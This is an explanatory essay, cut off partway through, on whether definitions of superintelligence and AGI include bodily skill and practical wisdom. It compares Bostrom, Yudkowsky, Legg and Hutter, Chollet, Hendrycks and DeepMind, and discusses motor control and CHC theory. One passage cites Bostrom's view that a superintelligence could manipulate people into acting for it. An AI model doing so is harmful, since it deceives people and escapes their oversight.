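# Would a superintelligence have physical skill and practical wisdom as well as cognitive ability?

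## How superintelligence has been defined

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far above that of the most capable humans. The word also refers to a system that has such intelligence, usually a future artificial intelligence (AI), although some writers include enhanced human brains or very large organisations. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly because a superintelligent machine might solve problems that people cannot, and might also be impossible to control. They broadly agree on a rough definition, that a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, but they have not settled which domains count. Mathematics and chess clearly do, but it is less clear whether playing the violin, laying bricks or knowing what to say to a grieving friend should be included.

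*Cognitive ability* is the capacity to perceive, remember, reason, plan and learn, regardless of the body's strength or precision. An *intellectual skill* is a learned ability that a person can exercise in thought alone, such as playing chess or proving theorems. An *embodied skill*, such as carpentry, surgery or playing the violin, requires controlled movement of a body. Both are kinds of *know-how*, the knowledge of how to do something, which may or may not reduce to knowledge of facts. *Practical wisdom*, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is excellence in judging what to do in particular situations, with good ends in view. Aristotle distinguished it from *cleverness*, skill in finding means to any end, good or bad. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, which are cognitive in most definitions, and superintelligence surpasses AGI.

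### From "intellectual activities" to "cognitive performance"

The classic definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wanted this definition so that he could argue that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would design still better ones, producing what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

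Good's argument requires only that machine design count as an intellectual activity. It holds whether or not violin playing counts too, and his definition does not specify where the boundary lies. In ordinary English, though, composing a fugue is an intellectual activity and shoeing a horse is not, however much the farrier depends on a practised brain. Good certainly meant more than calculation. He thought the computers of the day were faster and more accurate than people at routine work but less imaginative, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would have to close the gap in imagination. He also guessed that man would build the first such machine "in his own image", by which he meant that it would resemble the brain. He expected it to have vast artificial neural circuitry, and the theory he offered concerned the physical basis of meaning and recall.

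Three decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence more broadly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among those fields he named social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. People commonly say that computers lack wisdom and social skills, and that many clever people do too.

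Bostrom's 1998 definition is the most inclusive of the definitions for mental competences, but not for bodily ones. He left open what a superintelligence would consist of, and it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured cortical tissue. Cultured tissue has no hands, so if it can satisfy the definition, the definition cannot require a superintelligence to outplay the best violinists, unless the ability to direct hands attached later is enough. Bostrom did take breadth seriously, though. He ruled out companies and the scientific community, partly because they are not intellects and partly because a single brain outperforms them in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

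The word "cognitive" entered the definition later, and at first it did not narrow it. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) used "intelligence" for a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that included creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book smarts. He defined a superintelligence as a system with general ability that would far surpass the ablest people "in every significant cognitive domain". His list of capacities did not include physical strength, and he opens the essay by crediting humanity's dominant position to its brains rather than to special strength or sharp teeth.

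The definition that is now standard comes from the book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect whose "cognitive performance" is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". He dropped the examples from his earlier definition and changed "the best human brains" to "humans", although in the following chapter he returns to the best current human minds as the point of comparison. He also changed "practically every field" to "virtually all domains of interest", but does not indicate whose interest decides. Organisations, which the earlier definition excluded, can now qualify, at least in principle, because Bostrom recognises a "collective superintelligence" composed of many smaller intellects, though he denies that any present-day group comes close.

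By 2014, Bostrom no longer required a superintelligence to be wise. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence*, he suggests that wisdom is the ability to get the important things approximately right, and then imagines an organisation that lacks it. Its knowledge workers coordinate very efficiently and can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but they neglect the risk of extinction, and after a short burst of growth it collapses. Bostrom is willing to call this organisation a superintelligence if its collective intelligence is high enough, and he warns against packing every desirable trait into one concept of mental functioning. His 1998 paper had included "general wisdom" in its definition of superintelligence without explaining the phrase. Perhaps he changed his mind, or perhaps he had a less demanding idea of wisdom in mind in 1998.

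In the book, "cognitive performance" covers more than academic performance. To illustrate how minds can differ in quality, Bostrom mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. He takes such cases as evidence that ordinary adults have a range of specialised cognitive talents, so an ear for music counts as cognitive in his usage. It is less clear whether he counts motor control as cognitive. An endnote groups it with perception, common sense and language understanding as abilities for which the brain may have evolved dedicated circuitry, but he does not call it cognitive there.

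The expert surveys that Bostrom reports elsewhere in the same book used yet another standard. They concerned machines able to carry out most human professions, which would seem to include plumbing and nursing. Notes for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* on the book describe an ambiguity in the term "human-level". It could mean matching people at anything a person can be paid for, at anything a human is good for, or only at mental tasks. Every definition above has the same ambiguity, and none explicitly resolves it.

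### Book smarts and the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that most people picture the wrong thing when they hear the word "intelligence". He made the case in a draft chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The final chapter is usually cited as Yudkowsky (2008).

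Yudkowsky objects to thinking of intelligence in terms of differences between people. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the statistical factor behind this tendency the general factor, or *g*. Yudkowsky accepts this finding, but *g* describes variation within one species, which he compares to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". He uses "general intelligence" to mean a capacity that every normal human has and no lizard has. He argues that anyone who confuses the two will imagine a superintelligence as "book-smarts-in-a-box", a machine superb at chess or abstract mathematics but with no special gift for persuading people, reading a social situation or forming a long-term strategy. Replacing Einstein with a political genius such as Bismarck as the model of high intelligence does not correct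 the mistake, in his view, because the whole range from the village idiot to either man is a dot on the scale from amoeba to human.

Yudkowsky then argues that the qualities people usually contrast with book smarts, such as enthusiasm, social skills, education, musical talent and rationality, are all cognitive. Social skills, he writes, "reside in the brain, not the liver". He adds that few chief executives are chimpanzees, and that few mice are engineers, poets, martial artists or composers. In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on MIRI's website, he makes the same joke about charisma and the kidneys to mock people who picture intelligence as a chess grandmaster who cannot get a date.

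Bostrom criticizes a similar picture in chapter 6 of his 2014 book. He writes that people commonly assume a superintelligent machine would resemble a very clever but nerdy human, who is learned and logical but lacks intuition and social sense. He traces the assumption to experience with computers, which are good at arithmetic but bad at handling context, and to the reputation of the people who work with them. He allows that it might hold for an immature system whose main talent is improving AI, but argues that a system good enough at that task could build itself whatever other intellectual abilities it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. Press accounts of his view were not always so careful. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, presents Bostrom as a critic of the "math nerds" image but also as locating the danger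 in an agent that lacks common sense, which is close to the picture he rejects.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and extended it to physical skill. In the entry *Isn't intelligence overrated?* they describe the film stereotype of the clever character who lacks charisma, common sense or manual dexterity. Their own concept, which they call "the whole package", is meant to include everything that separates human brains from mouse brains. It covers walking on the moon, moving a crowd to tears with a speech, and a soldier's ability to "deftly aim a rifle". In a companion entry, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, they complain that English has no standard word for general mental competence that is free of nerd-versus-jock associations. The competence described there looks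 narrower, however, because the intelligent character is the one who predicts accurately and picks strategies that work. That would include a steady aim only if controlling one's own muscles counts as a strategic choice.

This reasoning is sound against the stereotype of the friendless chess player, because persuasion and strategy are mental abilities and nothing about machines limits them to chess. But Yudkowsky also cites musicians, martial artists and marksmen, and for them the argument is weaker than it looks. A skill is not cognitive just because it resides in the brain. The brain also regulates breathing and keeps people upright, and few would call either an intellectual achievement. The comparison with mice is flawed because a mouse lacks hands, reach and weight as well as a human brain, and any of these lacks would make it worse at karate. Even a perfect comparison would show only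 that martial arts depend on human intelligence, and they might depend on much else too.

### A concert pianist

A pianist about to play a Chopin nocturne has to read the score or remember it from an earlier reading. This takes perception and memory, which count as "cognitive performance" however the term is defined.

A pianist also has to interpret the piece. She decides that the melody should linger at the top of a phrase while the left hand keeps time, and that a passage should sound more resigned when it returns. Interpretation is also cognitive, if anything in the arts is. A teacher with arthritic hands can still do it, and may do it better than any of her pupils. A machine without hands could do it by specifying the timing and force of every note for a computer-controlled piano.

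A pianist's timing involves two abilities. The first is deciding when a note should sound, and choosing to play it a twentieth of a second late is part of interpretation. The second is making the note sound at that moment. To do this, she must allow for delays in her own nerves and muscles and in the piano, whose hammer takes longer to reach the string after a gentle stroke than after a hard one. Her brain makes that allowance, but she could not state it, and it would be of little use to someone with different hands.

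Motor control is the hardest case to classify. The pianist's nervous system selects which muscles to contract, in what order and how hard, and corrects the commands using touch and hearing. Motor control passes Yudkowsky's test, since most of this happens in the brain, and the rifleman example suggests that he and Soares would readily include it. It only partly meets the earlier definition of cognitive ability, because planning and learning a movement are cognitive but the precision of the fingers is not. Finger strength and hand span fail both tests. Training the nervous system does add some strength, but it can't make a small hand reach across ten white keys.

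Bostrom's discussion of whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a brain and run its structure as software, provides a test of this sorting. In his account, a high-fidelity emulation would keep the skills of the original brain. An emulated pianist would still know a nocturne and how it should sound, and would still send the same commands to fingers she no longer had. Bostrom notes that an emulation could act through robotic appendages. But if these differed in weight and reach from the hands she had trained, much of her technique would fail until she had practised with them, because her motor skill depended on the fit between her brain and her original hands.

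"Cognitive performance", then, includes reading, interpretation and the judgement involved in timing. It excludes finger strength, and it is unclear whether it includes motor control. A system might meet the 2014 definition and know exactly how the nocturne should sound, but be unable to play it.

### Four questions

Asking whether a superintelligence would play the piano or act wisely raises four separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, a superintelligence might acquire bodily skill even if such skill is not part of intelligence.

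Whether physical skill and practical wisdom count as intelligence is a question of classification. Philosophers of skill and psychologists who study mental tests have both worked on it. The answer affects what the word "superintelligence" means more than what any machine will do.

Motor skill could be necessary for developing intelligence even if it is not part of intelligence. Bostrom proposed a mild version of this idea in a 1998 paper. He wrote that a machine that imitated the brain would need a rich flow of sensory input, which cameras, microphones and tactile sensors could supply, and that robot limbs could let it interact with its surroundings.

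Whether a superintelligence would in fact have physical skill and practical wisdom is a matter of prediction. A system without hands might design some and learn to use them. Practical wisdom may be harder to acquire because it involves good ends, and according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* presents it, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

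In a piece for Oxford University Press, Bostrom places the danger of a superintelligence in its mind and thinks its body matters little, since it might manipulate people into acting for it even if it had no physical means of its own. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objects, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, that power in the real world comes more from authority and trust than from brilliant scheming. If that is right, a superintelligence could out-think everyone and still need authority and trust, which thinking alone does not provide.

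## What definitions of general intelligence count and leave out

Researchers who hope to build AGI have tried harder than most to list the abilities that general intelligence includes, because they need to know when they have succeeded. Their lists also matter for superintelligence, which might lack any ability that AGI can do without. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain and can work almost anywhere "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". This wording is ambiguous about manual work, because it is debatable whether a job such as driving a warehouse forklift needs a human intelligence, even if it needs a person.

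To see which of the later definitions require physical skill, it helps to ask whether an imaginary system that reasons perfectly but has no physical skill would meet them. Even if someone connected this system to a pair of robotic hands, it would know what the hands should do but send them the wrong commands. Such a system may be impossible, since perfect reasoning might be enough to work out the right commands, but it is still useful for comparing the definitions.

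### Goals in every computable environment

The most abstract definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

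- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π,μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
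- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- Υ(π), the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment can be any game, puzzle or problem. In Legg and Hutter's example, two coins are tossed and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, it does best by always guessing one. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some such weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity, so a plain average over all of them is impossible.

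The formula treats the agent only as a rule for choosing actions, so any hands belong to the environment, as the piano does. Finger strength therefore cannot raise an agent's score, but choosing the right commands for the fingers can. Legg and Hutter point out that, with some renaming, their set-up also describes control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and robot arms. Motor control, the hardest part of the pianist's skill to classify, thus counts as intelligence here. One important gap is that the agent and the environment take turns, so the agent, unlike a pianist, can think for as long as it likes before each movement.

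How much motor control counts depends on the weight each environment gets. Suppose there are only two environments. One is a reasoning puzzle with a complexity of 10 bits and a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1024. The other is a motor task, such as guiding an arm to a target, with a complexity of 12 bits and a weight of 2^(−12), or 1/4096. A pure reasoner that earns the full reward in the puzzle and nothing in the motor task scores 4/4096 out of a possible 5/4096, or 80%. If the puzzle had 12 bits and the motor task 10, the same reasoner would score 1/4096 out of 5/4096, or 20%.

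Complexities can shift in this way because the length of a program depends on the language. K(μ) therefore depends on a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. The puzzle has a short program on a machine with built-in commands for logic, while the motor task has one on a machine with built-in commands for joints and friction. By a standard theorem, changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. That limit is too loose to help much here, because a translation program can be far longer than two bits, and two bits either way took the pure reasoner from 80% to 20%.

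Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that, for any single environment, someone can choose a reference machine that makes an agent's score, Υ, depend almost wholly on its performance there. Depending on the machine, Υ could measure almost nothing but proving theorems, or almost nothing but reaching for a cup. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, for instance to the machine with the fewest internal states. This would stop people from picking a machine to get the result they want, but the smallest machine could still favour one kind of task by accident.

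A second difficulty, raised in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. A realistic simulation of a violin, with its bow, strings and the fingers to play them, would surely take a program much longer than 100 bits, as would a realistic courtroom. An agent's score might therefore reflect its ability to balance a simulated pole, but it would barely reflect musicianship or legal argument.

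Nobody can use the formula as a test, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. It is useful for showing what follows if intelligence means success at goals of every kind. The agent with the highest score is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical learner, which eventually performs as well in any environment as a general agent can, including environments where the actions are motor commands. By Legg and Hutter's definition, a pure reasoner could be fairly intelligent, but the most intelligent agent possible would also be good at controlling a body.

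### Learning a skill and having one

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Chollet thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, arguing that a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks with hardly any intelligence. If two students start the violin with the same background and practise for the same number of hours, the one who plays better at the end has shown more intelligence by Chollet's definition.

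On this view, the pure reasoner's clumsiness is not evidence against its intelligence until it has practised. If it then learned slowly, that would count against it only if the "scope of tasks" included physical ones, such as bowing a violin, as well as abstract puzzles. Chollet wants general AI to be compared with human intelligence, which suggests a broad scope, since people learn to walk, write and tie shoelaces as well as to reason. But the best-known tests to come out of his work, the ARC-AGI series, do not require bodily skill. The third version places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, these environments "isolate abstract reasoning".

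A pure reasoner should therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already has. It scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). ARC Prize, which runs the test, had warned that even a perfect score should not count as proof of AGI. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more general doubt about Chollet's definition, accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that such a sprawling notion reduces to it.

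### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really arrived?"), finds three conditions in this definition: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people and do it largely on its own. The conditions do not include consciousness, emotion or human-like thinking. They also do not name physical skill, although much paid work is physical.

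Whether the pure reasoner would pass depends on how one measures "most". Suppose that desk work earns 60% of all wages but 60% of workers do manual jobs. A system that did all the desk work better than people would pass by share of wages but fail by share of workers. The wage measure would also be unstable. If machines made desk work almost free, people would spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on nursing, building and repair. The same system could then drop below half without getting worse at anything.

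In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (Kagi News, 2026) lists the tasks that OpenAI put forward, including circuit-board design, tax returns, financial modelling and building video games. People do all of these at a desk, so in practice OpenAI's case for AGI did not rest on physical work.

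Some older proposals would have required physical skill. AGI Society reviews the Coffee Test, which is associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass, a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines would have to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do. A machine that could only reason would fail the Coffee Test, and would fail the employment test for any job that needs hands. AGI Society concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

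### Physical ability as an optional extra

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed nine earlier definitions and proposed grading systems by performance, from no AI to superhuman, and by generality, from narrow to general. One of their six principles is to focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues suggest that the ability to perform physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

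The pure reasoner therefore passes. It would even qualify as a superintelligence, because Morris and colleagues use that name for general systems at the superhuman level, and their "general" category covers a wide range of non-physical tasks. This compromise is sensible but incomplete. If physical ability adds to generality, a robot that could also cook and repair engines should rank above an otherwise identical system that could not, yet the scheme has no higher category for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions of AGI against common criteria, finds a related weakness, which is that Morris and colleagues set requirements for a future set of tests but do not supply one that anybody could run.

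### Ten domains from mental testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition that comes with scores. Its 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and takes its list of abilities from the psychology of mental testing.

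Their source is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It summarises more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering pairs of items or scanning a picture for a shape. Broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing are in the middle, and the general factor, *g*, is at the top. Psychologists keep revising the theory, so the number of broad abilities varies between accounts. Since about 2000, most major intelligence tests that psychologists give face to face have followed CHC, explicitly or not.

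Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten domains based on the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. They adapted tasks from human tests, so that an evaluator could check, for example, whether a system can recall a list, rotate a shape in imagination or work out what another person believes. A score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
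|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are out of date. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, lists no later models, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The scores still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, because a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

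The definition includes two musical abilities under auditory processing, rhythm and musical judgement, each worth 1% of the total score. The rhythm tasks include repeating a pattern, telling two patterns apart and keeping time by playing or humming along. For musical judgement, a system has to say which of two notes is higher or find the wrong note in a passage. GPT-5 scored zero on both abilities. If the definition is applied strictly, a system that was perfect in everything except music would score 98% and would not count as AGI.

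Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and tactile sensing because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". An actuator turns a signal into movement, as a muscle or motor does. The pure reasoner could therefore score 100%, minus a few points discussed below.

### Mind, actuators and sensors

CHC theory itself also includes olfactory, tactile, psychomotor and kinesthetic abilities, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a different way to interpret the performance of AI systems. Psychomotor abilities concern the control of movement, and kinesthetic ability is the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they leave out kinesthetic abilities. They attribute these to "alternative frameworks" such as Howard Gardner's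 theory of multiple intelligences, but CHC theory, on which they base their definition, includes them too.

At least one paper already treats the shorter list as if it were the full theory. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has a separate score for embodiment, meaning how well a system acts through a physical body, and states that embodiment has "no direct CHC analogue". That is true of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, but not of CHC as a whole. The LAPITHS proposal, by contrast, keeps a sensory and motor domain as one of only five.

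If movement were added to the ten domains as an eleventh with equal weight, a system without physical skill could score at most 10/11, or about 91%. If psychomotor, kinesthetic and tactile abilities each had their own domain, the limit would fall to 10/13, or about 77%. These limits reflect how finely the abilities are divided more than how much movement matters. But since only 100% counts as AGI, giving physical skill even a 1% share would prevent a system without it from qualifying.

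It makes sense to exclude some physical qualities from a definition of general intelligence, because a stronger motor or a sharper camera does not make a system more intelligent. But motor control is different from the quality of an actuator. Two people with equally good hands can differ greatly in how well they use them, and much of that difference is in the brain. Touch also requires interpretation. Someone feeling for a light switch in the dark has to work out what their fingers are touching.

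Hendrycks and colleagues do not apply their reason consistently either. They give up to 3% for the naturalness of a system's synthesised voice, though voice is an output and depends partly on how well the system produces sound. Under speed, they include moving a pointer fluently, for example by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. This tests motor control in a person, and even in a machine it tests control of movement in two dimensions. One of the visual reasoning tasks asks which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, so a system gets credit for knowing the movement but not for being able to make it.

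The treatment of the senses is similarly uneven. A deaf historian could score at most 88%, losing 10% for auditory processing and 2% for auditory working memory, whereas a paralysed historian who answered by some other means might lose very little. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that they are measuring what a mind does with sound, and that no sensible psychologist would use a hearing test to measure a deaf person's intelligence. But the same reply would justify including touch and movement. An evaluator could keep the quality of the hardware out of the score by giving every system the same simulated arm and comparing how well they controlled it.

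The exclusion is easier to defend as a choice of subject. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from *Replacement AI*, which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people and make human labour economically obsolete. They list superintelligence separately and adopt Bostrom's cognitive definition of it. A researcher may reasonably measure one of these at a time, as long as nobody takes a score of 100% to mean that a system can do whatever an educated adult can.

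### Weights and repeated tests

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to treating intelligence as a checklist at all. If speed and memory count equally, a system that scored 90% for speed but could store no memories would still collect nine points for speed. Reynolds objects to this equal weighting because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds also objects to testing only once. If a system scored 70% for reasoning one day and 30% the next, after losing access to its earlier context, the first score would be misleading.

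Reynolds proposes thinking of general intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a concept from the philosophy of biology. The members of a species share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Similarly, an intelligent system would have a set of abilities and mechanisms that keep the set together when conditions change. An ability would then deserve more weight the more the others depend on it. Researchers could measure that dependence by weakening one ability and observing the effect on the others. Until they do, Reynolds would combine evidence on how closely each ability correlates with *g* in people with judgements about which abilities support others.

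Reynolds's illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Recalculating GPT-5's domain scores with them raises its total from 57% to about 64%, because its strongest domains gain weight. Although Reynolds considers long-term storage essential, it gets only 7%, less than under equal weights, so a system with no lasting memory loses less than before. Any stronger penalty for lacking memory has to come from the second half of the proposal, which adds three measures of stability: whether a system's profile of strengths holds up under changed conditions, whether it still knows what someone taught it a week earlier, and whether it corrects its mistakes when it tries again. The overall figure is the cube root of the product of the three, so one very low score pulls it down. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.54.

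The definition still leaves out physical skill. Reynolds acknowledges that a system could score 95% and still lack motor control, touch and the ability to find its way around a building, and says that these need separate assessment. But the cluster theory offers a better reason for including or excluding movement than the argument about actuators and sensors. Under that theory, whether movement belongs in the cluster depends on whether weakening a system's control of movement would also damage its reasoning or learning.

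A more radical objection applies to every list of this kind. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that evaluating language models with categories drawn from human test results may be a category error. CHC theory groups abilities that go together in people, who all have bodies and grow up among other people. Abilities might group differently in machines. If they do, we can't decide whether general intelligence in a machine includes movement by noting that the full theory includes it or that the ten domains leave it out.

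### Motor control as a cognitive faculty

In March 2026 Google DeepMind returned to the subject with a list of faculties that includes movement. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including those by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. They propose ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning and self-control, problem solving, and social cognition. Generation, the ability to produce outputs, includes motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". Burnell and colleagues separate deciding what to do from carrying it out, and count both.

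Burnell and colleagues leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of their detailed list for now. They think these senses could help a system cook or manufacture things, but consider their importance for intelligence unclear. They don't count speed as a faculty either. In their view it is only partly cognitive, because it also depends on hardware and the network connection, but they would still measure it.

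Hendrycks and colleagues made the opposite choices, giving speed a tenth of the total and leaving out motor control. Both groups drew on the same psychological research, and both wanted to separate a mind from its equipment. Their disagreement over speed and motor control suggests that the research does not by itself determine which abilities count as cognitive.

The pure reasoner might still do well under the 2026 scheme. Burnell and colleagues would test a system on each faculty and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They do not specify how much each task counts toward a faculty's score. If the four kinds of generation (text, sound, actions and thoughts) counted equally, and actions were divided equally into motor control, computer control and tool use, motor control would make up one twelfth of the generation score. A system that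 excelled at the rest could outscore most people on generation even if it could not pick up a spoon. The weakness would appear in the detailed profile but might not be apparent from the faculty's score.

Attaching equipment could also change a system's measured intelligence. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including any built-in tools, because a modern AI is more than a single model and its parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. By the same logic, a system without hands could score higher if its makers added a robotic arm that had its own control software, even if the system's reasoning stayed the same.

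None of these schemes has a heading for practical wisdom, but they cover parts of it. Burnell and colleagues include understanding other people, negotiation and knowledge of one's own limits, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social understanding over several domains, such as common sense and reasoning about what others believe. All three still measure something closer to Aristotle's cleverness than to his practical wisdom, because they don't count good goals as part of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues class a system's willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values as propensities, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do, and evaluate them separately. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the rewards, so an agent that efficiently pursued a terrible goal would score as highly as one that pursued a good goal.

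### Public and legal wording

Outside these technical schemes, people often treat physical ability as an afterthought. After listing mental tasks that AI systems still did badly, Todd adds in *Do we already have AGI?*, "(Not to mention physical capabilities like making a sandwich.)" Others have begun to give it a separate name. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes AI that acts on the physical world from conventional digital AI and sets "Physical AGI" as the ultimate goal of physical AI. If that usage spreads, "AGI" on its own will increasingly mean general intelligence without physical ability.

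The best-known campaign text, the *Statement on Superintelligence* published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that had no physical skill but reasoned this well would fit that description, while a robot that outplayed every violinist and outran every athlete but reasoned no better than an ordinary adult would not.

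A prohibition is probably safer if its definition requires only cognitive abilities, because a developer could escape a broader one by leaving out any other ability it required. If a law covered only systems that also surpassed people at physical tasks, a company could lawfully build one that surpassed everyone at research, persuasion and strategy but not at physical tasks. A company that wants to announce AGI instead benefits from a narrower definition, because its system has fewer abilities to demonstrate.

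## Whether bodily skill is a form of intelligence

Researchers who define AGI disagree about motor control largely because they disagree about what "cognitive" covers. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about a closely related question, whether a skilled movement, such as a boxer slipping a punch, is itself intelligent or is only guided by intelligent thinking. If the movement itself is intelligent, a machine that reasons well but moves badly may lack some intelligence.

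### Ryle's boxer and Dreyfus's expert

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", the picture of the mind as a private inner thing that somehow operates a body. Ryle traced this picture mainly to Descartes and thought it rested on a category mistake, like that of a visitor who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is. On his view, someone who watches a clown's well-timed fall and then asks where the intelligence was makes a similar mistake, because the intelligence was in the way the clown fell.

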